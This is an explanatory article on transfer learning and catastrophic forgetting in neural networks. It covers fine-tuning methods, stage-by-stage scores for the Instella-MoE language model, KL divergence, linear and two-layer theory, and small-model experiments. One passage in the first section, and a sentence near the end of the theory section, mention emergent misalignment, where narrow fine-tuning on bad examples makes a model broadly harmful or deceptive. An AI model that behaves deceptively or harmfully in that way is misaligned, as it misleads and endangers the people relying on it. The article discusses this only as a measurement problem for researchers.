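# Transfer learning in deep neural networks: when earlier training helps, and when fine-tuning harms other abilities

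## What transfer learning is and how its effects are measured

Transfer learning reuses what a neural network learned from one body of data when training it for another task. A hospital with two thousand labelled scans, for example, will rarely train a network on those scans alone. It will take a network that already classifies ordinary photographs and continue training it on the scans. Wu and He (2025), in *Trustworthy Transfer Learning*, define the aim as better prediction on the new task than learning from that task's data alone would give. Current language models also depend on transfer learning. However, the earlier training does not always help, and the later training can make a network lose abilities it had before.

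### From source task to target task

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights. For each example, the network produces an output, a formula called the loss measures how wrong that output is, and an optimiser adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss. The source task is what the network learns first, and the target task is what its owners then adapt it to. Pretraining is the first, broad training, usually on a large general dataset. Fine-tuning is further training of that network on a narrower dataset or objective.

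Adaptation methods differ in which weights they update. Wu and He describe a deep network as a function g, which turns an input into a list of numbers called features, followed by a function h, which turns the features into a prediction. Linear probing freezes g and trains a single linear layer as the new h. Putting the old h back restores the original network, but the new task can use only the features g learned in pretraining. Full fine-tuning updates both g and h, which usually fits the target task better but can overwrite what the network learned in pretraining.

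LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA uses W + BA in place of W, where B has 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only the 65,536 numbers in A and B, 0.4% as many as in W. Removing BA restores the original model exactly, but while BA is in place, the model can still do worse on old tasks.

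### One language model, stage by stage

Instella-MoE, a language model with 16 billion weights, is a convenient example because *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives test scores after almost every training stage. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learned to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. The loss was cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It ended at roughly 1.7, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 18% for the correct token (e^−1.7 ≈ 0.18). A uniform guess over the model's vocabulary of 128,896 tokens would give the correct token a probability of less than one in 100,000.

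The model then went through two more rounds of next-token training on narrower data. The first used about 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and science. The second used long documents to extend the input the model can handle from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. The long documents taught the model to use long inputs, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 77.1 to 62.8, and its score on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 59.9 to 55.0. Researchers call such a loss of earlier performance forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is abrupt and large. The scores fell even though Liu and colleagues had mixed in material of the earlier kind, a technique called replay. Training on another 20 billion tokens heavy in mathematics and code then raised the GSM8K score to 81.5, but lowered the average on RULER, a test of finding information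 in long inputs, from 83.9 to 79.4.

The next stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce a fixed set of example answers. This set had about 2.9 million answers with written-out reasoning. Liu and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. In each pair, one answer came from a strong model and the other from a much weaker one.

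In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from scores on its own answers rather than from example answers. At each step of Liu and colleagues' RL training, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts, and a program scored each answer by the fraction of the prompt's instructions (such as a word limit) that it followed. The update raised the probability of answers that scored above the average for their group of eight and lowered the probability of those that scored below it. For example, an answer worth 10 points in a group averaging 6 had a weight of +4. Training data are called on-policy when they are sampled from the current model. For speed, Liu and colleagues let sampling run one step behind the updates, so their RL data were very nearly on-policy.

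| Checkpoint of Instella-MoE | IFEval (following instructions) | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | MBPP+ (short programs) | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 81.5 | 71.4 | 61.6 | 74.4 |
| After DPO | 77.1 | 73.2 | 62.0 | 75.0 |
| After RL on instructions | 84.1 | 65.2 | 63.2 | 74.0 |
| After a final repair stage | 83.7 | 73.4 | 62.0 | 75.7 |

RL raised the DPO model's instruction-following score by 7 points, but the result was only 2.6 points above the SFT model because DPO had lowered the score by 4.4. The measured benefit of a stage therefore depends on which earlier checkpoint is the baseline. Competition mathematics fell by 8 points while the average of eleven tests changed by only one, so the drop would be easy to miss from the average alone. The 1.2-point rise on MBPP+ would be an example of backward transfer, which is improvement on earlier or untrained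 tasks caused by later training, but a gain that small may be noise.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes much the same chain. Each stage starts from the checkpoint that the previous one produced, and the team tests throughout to catch regressions. For the largest model, the team trained five separate RL specialists from one checkpoint and merged their weights before a last round of SFT. "Fine-tuning" a current model can thus mean half a dozen successive trainings, any of which can help or harm its abilities.

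### Measuring how far a model has moved

Test scores record right and wrong answers. KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and researchers use it to compare a model's outputs before and after fine-tuning even where no answer is right. For distributions P and Q over the same possible outputs x,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

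where the sum runs over all x. Suppose that a model answers a certain question "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each, and that after fine-tuning it answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with 0.1. Taking the fine-tuned model as P and the original as Q:

D = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

If nothing had changed, D would be 0. Swapping the two models gives 0.511, so a reported KL figure is hard to interpret without knowing which model came first. The figure also depends on which prompts the researchers averaged over. It doesn't show whether the model got better or worse, because D is 0.368 whether the correct answer is "yes", which would make the change an improvement, or "no", which would make it a decline.

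The repair stage in the table above uses the formula. Liu and colleagues went back to the DPO model and trained it on its own answers. For each token it produced, they subtracted the log-probability assigned by the model in training from the one assigned by a frozen "teacher" model. Averaged over the trained model's own output, that difference equals −D(trained‖teacher), so increasing it brings the trained model closer to the teacher. The teacher was the RL model for instruction prompts and the original DPO model for all other prompts. Using the DPO model as a teacher kept performance in mathematics and code near its earlier level.

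Many RL recipes include a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model. Liu and colleagues left it out of the instruction stage to let the model change more. They report no matching run with the penalty, so we can't tell from their results whether omitting it caused the loss of mathematical ability.

### Three separate questions

People who ask whether transfer "worked" may mean any of three things, and authors who seem to disagree are often answering different ones.

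To test whether pretraining helps on a target task, researchers train two networks of the same architecture on the target data, one starting from pretrained weights and the other, the from-scratch control, from random weights. Transfer is positive if the pretrained network does better than the control and negative if it does worse. The result can depend on when the networks are compared, since a pretrained network may lead early in training and trail at the end.

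To measure whether fine-tuning damages a network's earlier abilities, researchers compare its performance before and after fine-tuning on tasks other than the target. This comparison doesn't use a control trained from random weights. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the early work, describes two measures of damage: whether the network still produces the old answers, and how quickly it relearns them. Networks that seemed to have lost everything by the first measure could often recover it after very little retraining, though later work found cases where the loss was more severe.

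Instella-MoE shows how hard it is to distinguish recovering an intact skill from learning it afresh. Its GSM8K score fell during a training stage of 194 billion tokens, then recovered within 20 billion more, which looks like quick relearning. But the recovery data included synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K. When Liu and colleagues used a broad general mixture instead, the score reached only 64.5, compared with 80.5 for a mixture that stressed mathematics. That looks more like new learning than the recovery of an intact skill, although a short refresher on mathematics could produce the same pattern.

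Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. For example, a model fine-tuned on customer-service transcripts might answer a question about bereavement more curtly than before, without any test score falling. A much more serious change is emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly harmful or deceptive after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. KL divergence can measure the size of a change on a given prompt, but a person or another model has to judge what kind of change it is. Neither step detects changes on prompts that nobody thought to try.

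A hypothetical example shows the difference between the first two questions. A firm fine-tunes a pretrained language model to classify contract clauses. For comparison, it also trains a network with the same architecture on the same clauses, starting from random weights.

| Task (percent correct, invented) | From-scratch control | Pretrained, before fine-tuning | Pretrained, after fine-tuning | Result |
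|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses (target) | 62 | 35 | 81 | Positive transfer: 81 − 62 = +19 |
| Arithmetic | – | 70 | 58 | Forgetting: 70 − 58 = 12 points lost |
| Reading comprehension | – | 64 | 67 | Backward transfer: 67 − 64 = +3 |

Fine-tuning raised the model's score on contracts by 46 points, from 35 to 81. The benefit of pretraining is the model's 19-point lead over the control. If the control had scored 85, this would be a case of negative transfer, even though the 46-point gain and the rows for arithmetic and reading would be the same. The three rows also don't measure how the model now handles requests for medical advice. To find that out, the firm would have to test the model on such requests before and after fine-tuning.

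### Where the ideas came from

Stevo Bozinovski and the psychologist Ante Fulgosi published a paper on transfer in neural networks in 1976, although the study of the subject is usually dated to the early 1990s. Their paper included a numerical index that separated positive, negative and absent transfer. It stayed unknown for so long mainly because it was in Croatian, according to *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976* (Bozinovski, 2020). In experiments from 1976 to 1978, a simple network learned to tell letters apart on a coarse grid. It needed 12 teaching steps to learn E, F and T from a blank start, but only 3 after learning A, B and T. Earlier training could also slow learning. A blank network learned A and B in 2 steps, while one that had first learned E and F needed 8.

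Pratt, Mostow and Kamm (1991), in *Direct Transfer of Learned Information Among Neural Networks*, moved weights from small networks trained on subtasks into a larger one, which made learning up to ten times faster on two speech-recognition tasks. Soon afterwards Lorien Pratt, in *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*, tested copying source weights unchanged on seven tasks and found that the resulting networks ended up worse than networks started at random. Pratt attributed this to large weights. The training rule does not scale its corrections to the size of a weight, and a unit with large weights tends to produce outputs near the extremes of its range, where corrections shrink. Units that were useless for the new task therefore changed little. When Pratt rescaled each unit's weights by how well that unit already separated the target classes, the networks learned faster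 than randomly started ones on six of the seven tasks and finished equally accurate.

Pratt treated performance on the source task as unimportant and left it to "sequential learning", then a separate line of work. McCloskey and Cohen had already found a problem there in 1989, when they trained a network on one set of sums and then on another, and it lost its ability to do the first. They named the effect catastrophic interference, and French credits them and Ratcliff, who published in 1990, with bringing it to the field's attention. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes the same problem in modern deep networks, which "almost completely lack this ability to learn continually". That claim is too strong for a model like Instella-MoE, which still solved 62.8% of the school problems after 194 billion tokens of further training, some of them chosen to preserve old skills.

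### Which studies can answer which question

The only way to show that pretraining helped is to compare the pretrained network with one trained from scratch, which is often impractical. For example, nobody would train a 16-billion-weight network from random weights using RL on instruction following, because it would write gibberish and earn almost no reward. Most evidence on whether pretraining helps therefore comes from smaller networks and from scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the results of training runs of increasing size.

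Forgetting is easier to study, because anyone with the checkpoints from before and after training can test both. The K2 Team released 380 checkpoints across its six models, and Liu and colleagues released one from every major stage. Comparing checkpoints can show that an ability declined between two stages, but seldom why, because data, objective and learning rate all tend to change at once. Finding the cause requires training the same starting model several ways and varying only one factor, such as the training method (SFT or RL on the same problems) or the skill being taught.

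To measure a fine-tuned model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, researchers need prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Preferably, they also fine-tune a second copy of the model on harmless data in the same format, because otherwise they cannot separate the effect of bad examples from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Researchers can use theory to derive when transfer must help or harm under stated assumptions, and they can inspect a network's internals to test explanations for changes already measured.

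## What theory predicts about help and harm

Training on one task changes a network's performance on another because both tasks use the same weights. For small networks and idealised data, researchers can calculate whether performance improves or worsens, and by how much.

### One training step

A task's gradient lists how fast its loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, subtracts η times the gradient from the weights, where η is a small number called the step size. Suppose that the network takes one step on task A, whose gradient is g_A, and that task B's gradient at the same weights is g_B. B's loss then changes by about

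−η (g_A · g_B),

where the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results.

Suppose a network has two weights, the learning rate η is 0.01, and the gradient of task A's loss is g_A = (3, 1). If task B's gradient is g_B = (1, 2), the dot product is 3 + 2 = 5, and a training step on A lowers B's loss by 0.05. If g_B = (−1, 2), the dot product is −3 + 2 = −1, and the same step raises B's loss by 0.01. The simplest argument for replay is that, even in this second case, a step on the sum of the two gradients, (2, 3), would lower both losses, A's by 0.09 and B's by 0.04.

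The formula holds only for small steps. Once the network has finished learning A, A's gradient is close to zero, so the formula predicts that a step on B will have almost no effect on A. The effect then depends mainly on the curvature of A's loss. At a minimum, a small step either raises the loss or leaves it unchanged, so a small step on B can't improve A and will usually harm it slightly. Backward transfer therefore requires some room for improvement on the old task. Predicting the combined effect of thousands of steps requires following training to its end, which is possible for linear models.

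### Forgetting between two compatible tasks

A linear model multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds the results. Let the true weights be (1, 1), so that the correct answer to any input is the sum of its two numbers. Task A has one training input, (1, 0), with answer 1. Task B has one training input, (cos θ, sin θ), which is at an angle θ to A's input and has answer cos θ + sin θ. The weights (1, 1) solve both tasks, so the tasks do not conflict.

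Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent on A moves the weights only along A's input and stops at (1, 0). On B's input this model answers cos θ, which is too low by sin θ. Training on B makes up the difference by moving along B's input:

(1, 0) + sin θ · (cos θ, sin θ) = (1 + sin θ cos θ, sin² θ).

On A's input, the model now outputs 1 + sin θ cos θ instead of the correct value, 1. Its squared error on A is sin² θ cos² θ, or sin²(2θ)/4.

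| Angle between the inputs | Error on B with no training | Error on B after learning A | Error on A after then learning B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30° | 1.87 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 45° | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Identical tasks and unrelated tasks cause no forgetting, and forgetting is greatest when the angle between the tasks is 45 degrees. Help and harm also occur together. At 45 degrees, learning A removes three quarters of the error on B before any training on B, and learning B then brings back a quarter of the untrained model's error on A.

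Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analyze the general case. Their models have more weights than any one task can determine, and they assume, as above, that some set of weights solves every task. On each task, gradient descent converges to the solution nearest its starting weights. A new task therefore never moves the model further from the weights that solve every task, though it can still raise the error on an old one. In the 45-degree example, the distance to (1, 1) falls from 1 to 0.71 while the error on A rises from 0 to 0.25. When tasks have many inputs, several "principal angles" replace θ. The model is certain to retain what it learned on A, whatever the correct answers are, only if every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees.

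If training alternates between tasks A and B, the angle between them that gives the largest error falls from 45 degrees after one round to about 13 degrees after ten, because training on nearly identical tasks moves the weights towards the joint solution very slowly. By the formula of Evron and colleagues, the largest possible error, averaged over both tasks, also falls, from 0.125 to about 0.009.

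Forgetting can be far worse in long sequences of tasks that never repeat. Evron and colleagues construct a series in which each task closely resembles the one before, but the last is almost at right angles to most of the others. By the end, the model has forgotten nearly everything. Going through the same tasks repeatedly, in a fixed cycle or in random order, prevents this, and the error eventually goes to zero. That's a reason to worry about chains of fine-tuning stages in which nobody revisits the early material, even if each stage looks like a small change.

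### Two kinds of similarity

A linear model can't learn new features, so *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) analysed networks with a hidden layer of nonlinear units. A "student" network learned to imitate one fixed "teacher" network and then a second, using a separate output layer for each. Lee and colleagues measured task similarity as the cosine of the angle between the teachers' input weights. Forgetting again peaked at intermediate similarity. They suggest that a student can devote different hidden units to two unrelated teachers, and that partial overlap makes this harder.

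Just after the switch to the second task, students learned faster if their two teachers were similar. Later, only students whose teachers were nearly unrelated reached a low error, while the rest stalled on a plateau. The stalled students would have learned the second task without trouble from random weights, so this is negative transfer that appears only late in training.

Two tasks can also share features but differ in how a network combines them into an answer. Sorting digits into odd and even and sorting them into small and large can use the same features with different output weights. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could use the same output weights. When Lee and colleagues varied the two kinds of similarity separately in simulations of wide networks, similar output weights made forgetting start faster. Peak forgetting was lowest when the features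 were different and the output weights identical, but long-run forgetting was lowest when both overlapped completely. Whether similar tasks interfere more therefore depends on the kind of similarity and when forgetting is measured.

### A ceiling on target error

For a real pair of tasks, nobody knows the angles. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, looked for a guarantee in terms of quantities that one can at least partly measure. They consider a classifier h that learns to choose between two labels on source data and then works on target data unchanged. Its target error satisfies

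ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

A version for finite samples adds a term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled examples grows.

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target inputs that h gets wrong.
- ½ d(S, T) measures how differently the two sets of inputs look to the family of classifiers under consideration. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and ½ d is the largest gap between those shares that any pair produces. Estimating it takes no labels. A rough method is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs: the better it does, the larger d is.
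- λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family can reach. It is large when the two tasks call for conflicting answers.

To prove the bound, let h\* be the classifier that attains λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree on target inputs. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on source inputs by at most ½ d. They can disagree on a source input only if one of them is wrong there, so their disagreement rate on source inputs is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

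Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 5% of existing users' mail, ½ d is 0.10 for a new user's mail, and λ is 0.04. The filter will then misclassify at most 19% of the new user's mail, and it may well misclassify only 2%. If ½ d were 0.97, the bound would exceed 100% and rule out no error rate. A high bound does not prove that transfer will fail. For example, a classifier that tells cats from dogs in photographs might do equally well on drawings, even though another classifier could separate photographs from drawings perfectly.

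A large λ rules out low error on both the source and the target, since by definition no classifier's two errors can add up to less than λ. If λ were 0.6, a filter with a 5% error rate on the source would have an error rate of at least 55% on the target. This minimum applies only to a filter used unchanged, because fine-tuning can increase source errors while reducing target errors. The theorem also doesn't compare transfer with training from scratch, so it can't establish negative transfer.

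Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, identify a different gap in more recent theory. Many analyses bound the target error after pretraining on m examples and fine-tuning on n examples by m^(−α) + n^(−β). Because β is constant, more pretraining doesn't change how fast the bound falls with target data, although in practice larger pretrained models need fewer target examples. They prove that the rate does improve if inserting a small trainable module is enough to adapt the pretrained model, and if the module can be simpler when more data went into pretraining. This condition has to be tested empirically, and in their experiments on image networks and on adding vision to language models, larger pretrained models could be adapted with shallower modules.

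### When pretrained weights are worse than none

Determining exactly when transfer is negative requires exact formulas for the error with and without it. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (Boharon and Dar, 2026) derives such formulas for two ways of fitting d weights to target data. Ridge regression, which uses no pretrained model, penalises weights for their distance from zero, while the transfer method penalises them for their distance from the pretrained weights. Both use the best possible penalty strength. The comparison assumes random inputs with no preferred direction and a known rotation linking the two tasks, up to noise. Under these assumptions, no method without transfer beats ridge regression, so it is a strong baseline.

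With one pretrained model, transfer beats ridge regression when

σ_η² + d σ_ξ² / (|d − ñ| − 1) < b,

and loses to it when the inequality points the other way. Here b is the expected squared distance of the true target weights from zero, and σ_η² is the expected squared distance between the true weights of the two tasks once the rotation is undone. The remaining term is the cost of having learned the source weights from only ñ examples, whose labels contain noise of variance σ_ξ². When the source examples comfortably outnumber the weights, the left side is simply the expected squared distance from the pretrained weights to the true target weights. Transfer then helps if the pretrained weights are a better first guess than zero.

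For an illustration, let d = 100, b = 1, σ_η² = 0.3 and σ_ξ² = 0.5.

| Source examples (ñ) | Left side of the inequality | Transfer compared with ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.93 | Slightly better |
| 50 | 1.32 | Worse |
| 150 | 1.32 | Worse |
| 500 | 0.43 | Better |

Increasing the number of source examples from 20 to 50 makes transfer harmful instead of helpful. When there are about as many examples as weights, an unpenalised fit needs very large weights to match the noise in the labels, and those weights are a poor starting point for anything else. The number of target examples does not appear in the inequality, so it affects how much transfer helps or harms, but not which of the two happens.

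The condition is easier to meet with several pretrained models because their errors partly cancel. For m models, the right side becomes b(m + (m − 1)(1 − ρ)), where ρ is ñ/d if there are fewer source examples than weights, and 1 otherwise. With three models trained on 50 examples each, the right side rises from 1 to 4, which is enough for transfer to help.

These conditions concern average error. *Transfer Learning for Linear Regression* (Obst, Ghattas and colleagues, 2021) shows that the gain from fine-tuning a linear model also depends on the individual input. The same fine-tuned model can therefore be better than a model trained only on the target data for some inputs and worse for others.

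Linear theory can also show how large the benefit may be. Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, study source and target tasks with the same true weights but differently distributed inputs. They find that pretraining and then fine-tuning can make the error fall at a faster rate than any method could guarantee from either dataset alone. In one case covered by their formulas, the best guaranteed error falls as n^(−0.8) with either dataset alone and as n^(−0.9) with both, where n is the number of target examples. At a million target examples, the two errors differ roughly fourfold, ignoring constant factors. This faster rate requires the source inputs to vary much more than the target inputs in the directions where the target inputs hardly vary, so that each dataset supplies information the other lacks.

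Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*, derive negative transfer in a nonlinear network with two layers. Each input consists of a signal patch and a noise patch. Part of the signal, u, is common to both tasks, and the rest is specific to one task (v₂ for the target). The target network copies a fraction α of its filters, which are its groups of weights, from the source network and starts the rest at random. Training then updates all of them. The bound on test error shrinks as this ratio grows:

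(α² N₁² ‖u‖⁴ / σ₁⁴ + N₂² ‖u + v₂‖⁴ / σ₂⁴) / (d (α² N₁ σ₂² / σ₁² + N₂)).

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of source and target examples, σ₁ and σ₂ are the noise levels, and d is the size of a patch. The numerator represents signal and the denominator represents noise, and the first term in each comes from the copied filters. If the tasks share nothing (u = 0), copying adds nothing to the numerator but still increases the denominator. With 1,000 source examples, 100 target examples and equal noise, copying half the filters raises the bracketed expression in the denominator from 100 to 350.

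The cause is the size of the source weights. Long training on plentiful, clean source data produces large weights, and if these don't respond to the target's signal, they amplify its noise. Yuan and colleagues prove that transfer does harm when

‖u + v₂‖² / ‖u‖² ≥ α N₁ σ₂² / (N₂ σ₁²) ≥ C

for a sufficiently large constant C. In words, the copied weights must carry a lot of influence while the shared signal is only a small part of the target's signal. Pratt had blamed large weights too, but for being slow to change.

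In simulations with no shared signal, Yuan and colleagues found that copying filters made a network less accurate than one trained from scratch. Their tests on real photographs showed only gains. For example, the accuracy of a 34-layer network learning 20 classes of images rose from 68.4% to 80.4% when it inherited weights from a network trained on 80 other classes. The evidence for harm is therefore a proof and a simulation, and photographs of different objects probably share too much for copying to lower accuracy.

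### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Fine-tuning can also damage good features learned in pretraining. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) trace the problem to the output layer, or head. A new task usually needs a new head, which starts with random or zero weights. In full fine-tuning, the features change while the head is still wrong, and they change only for the kinds of input that appear in the fine-tuning data.

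As a small example of this effect, suppose the true weights are again (1, 1) and the pretrained network computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. This feature already equals the correct answer, so the head, which multiplies it by v, only needs v = 1. The fine-tuning data consist of the input (1, 0) with answer 1, and v starts at 0.

Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and learns v = 1, so the network also gives the right answer, 1, on the unseen input (0, 1). Full fine-tuning adjusts v, b₁ and b₂ together. The second number in the training input is 0, so the gradient for b₂ is 0 and b₂ never changes. b₁ grows along with v, and training stops when their product reaches 1, at b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The network is then correct on the training input but outputs 0.79 on (0, 1). Stopping early would not help, because v rises steadily from 0 and is closest to 1 at the end. Kumar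 and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks.

They then fine-tuned image networks on ten datasets. They tested each network on new images similar to its fine-tuning data and on images of a different kind, such as pictures from another source.

| Method | Accuracy on the same kind of images | Accuracy on a different kind |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83% | 66% |
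| Full fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |

A developer who tested only on the familiar kind of image would choose full fine-tuning and lose 7 points on the other kind. Full fine-tuning lost part of the benefit of pretraining, but this is not negative transfer, because both methods still beat training from scratch.

If the explanation is right, learning the head first should prevent the damage. In the small case, a network with v = 1 has no error to correct, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues tested this by linear probing first, then fine-tuning the full network. The combination beat full fine-tuning alone by 1 point on familiar images and 10 points on the different ones, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less. The theory assumes good features and a large difference between the two kinds of image. When Kumar and colleagues broke either assumption, by using a weaker pretrained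 network or nearly identical test images, full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on the second kind as well.

The result applies only partly to language models. Supervised fine-tuning normally keeps the pretrained output layer, which already works, so there is no random head to distort the features. But the other half of the argument doesn't depend on the head, and updates driven by a narrow set of inputs can still change the features for those inputs more than for others.

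### What the models leave out

The linear account of forgetting predicts that learning task B won't make a model forget task A if the angle between the tasks is zero. This prediction assumes that one set of weights solves every task. If A and B contain the same input with different correct answers, the angle is still zero, but learning B must overwrite the answer learned from A. Fine-tuning a model to refuse requests it used to answer creates this kind of conflict. The λ term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound accounts for such conflicts, but their theorem doesn't describe training.

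The theory is also limited in the size and depth of the networks it covers. Evron and colleagues note that results for linear regression also apply to very large networks whose weights barely move during training, but such networks hardly learn new features. Lee and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues allow features to change, but only in networks with two layers. Nobody has derived comparable formulas for a deep language model trained with a modern optimiser, and the quantities in the existing formulas, such as the distance between the true weights of two tasks, have no agreed equivalent in such a model.

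All of these analyses also assume the training data is fixed in advance, so they don't cover reinforcement learning (RL). Explaining why RL might limit forgetting requires a separate theorem about KL divergence.

The theories measure errors on tasks specified beforehand. Kumar and colleagues come closest to studying unfamiliar inputs, but the correct labels are still the same kind as in training. None of these formulas measures the change in behaviour called emergent misalignment.

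## Controlled experiments on small models

Small networks take little compute to train, so researchers can train one repeatedly, varying a single factor, and compare the results. Such experiments have found both forgetting and negative transfer.

### Learning the twos and losing the ones

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit addition sums that include a 1, continuing until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2, testing it on both sets after every round. The network learned the second set easily, but after one round it could no longer answer the first set properly. Its output for those sums was often closer to the pattern for a wrong number than to the pattern for the right one. Performance got worse in the first rounds even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which appeared in both sets.

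None of the new answers contradicted an old one, so conflicting answers can't explain the loss. In a second experiment, which showed that the order of training mattered, the network had to learn one list of responses for one context and another list for a second context. It learned both lists when McCloskey and Cohen trained it on them together, so it had enough weights for both, but it lost the first list when they trained it on one and then the other. They had copied the procedure from a 1959 study of human memory, in which people still remembered half of the first list after practicing the second. After the same amount of practice, the network retained almost none of the first list.

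McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the number of hidden units, lowering and raising the learning rate, practising the first list longer and freezing some of the weights. None of these changes reduced the interference to an acceptable level. In 1990, Ratcliff also found that extra hidden units did not help, although networks retained items learned in groups better than items learned one at a time.

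These networks started with random weights, whereas a pretrained model starts with a lot of relevant knowledge. McRae and Hetherington showed in 1993 that a network first trained on a random sample from a domain with strong regularities could then learn new items from that domain with little interference.

### Which layers change

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for where in a deep network forgetting happens. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their networks first learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, then dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The two tasks had separate output layers and shared all the others.

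After the second task, the networks had lost accuracy on the first. Ramasesh and colleagues compared each layer's response to the same images before and after the second task. Layers near the input had hardly changed, while layers near the output had changed a lot. Because this was only a correlation, they also reset some layers to their weights from the end of the first task. Resetting the layers nearest the output raised accuracy on the first task far more than resetting the same number nearest the input.

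Freezing the lowest layers throughout the second task also reduced accuracy on that task only slightly, so the features in those layers were useful for both tasks. The pattern held in three network designs, and in a second experiment where the class names stayed the same but the kinds of image within each class changed.

Ramasesh and colleagues found that a network forgot less of the first task when they trained only the new output layer for up to five passes before training the rest. This smaller result agrees with Kumar and colleagues' account of how a new output layer distorts good features.

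### Why moderately similar tasks interfere most

Ramasesh and colleagues then ran two experiments on task similarity whose results seemed to contradict each other. In one, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks. It forgot less when it was next trained on another pair of objects than when it was next trained on a pair of animals. In the other, a network first learned four classes, two of animals and two of objects. Training it on two new objects then reduced its accuracy more on the old object classes than on the old animal classes.

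They explained both results with a simplified network in which the second task changes only the output weights. One training step on the second task changes the output for an old image x by

−η Σ Θ(x, x′) · ∂L/∂f(x′),

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the new images x′. Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of the two images' features, so it is large if the network represents them similarly. The other factor measures how far the output for x′ still has to move. If the new images share no features with the old ones, Θ is zero and nothing changes. If the two tasks are identical, the network has almost no error left to correct. Forgetting needs both shared features and remaining error, so it peaks in between, as it did in the linear models of Evron and colleagues.

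In the first experiment, the network had been trained only on objects, so it had not learned to represent animals differently. Animal pictures activated many of the same features but required different outputs. The network in the second experiment had already learned to separate animals from objects, so training on more objects left the animal features largely unchanged.

This explanation implies that a network would forget less if it learned to represent unfamiliar images separately. Ramasesh and colleagues tested this by adding an "other" category, filled with images from the unused classes, to the first task, and forgetting fell. They also blended second-task images and labels with first-task ones in varying proportions, and forgetting was worst at intermediate blends. Forgetting therefore depends on how similar the tasks are in the network's own features, which depends on its earlier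 training. Two tasks that look alike to a person may have different features in the network, so a description of the tasks is a poor basis for predicting interference.

### Doing worse than a random start

Suppose a company trains an image classifier and later doubles its number of labelled images. It could continue training from the existing weights, called a warm start, or begin again from random weights. Ash and Adams (2019) compared the two in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They trained one copy of a network on half of a dataset until it stopped improving and then on all of it, and they trained another copy on the whole dataset from random weights.

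| Network and dataset | Accuracy from a random start | Accuracy from a warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| 18-layer network, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| 18-layer network, SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

This is negative transfer between two random halves of the same dataset. The source and target images have the same distribution and the labels never conflict, so neither task-difference term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound can explain it. Logistic regression showed no significant damage. Its loss has no separate local minima where training could get stuck, so the starting point should matter little.

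The deep networks fitted their training images equally well from either starting point and differed only in how well they did on new images. A few passes over the first half of the data were enough to cause the harm. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but training then took as long as it did from scratch. The final weights also had little relation to those learned on the first half, so the earlier training was in effect lost.

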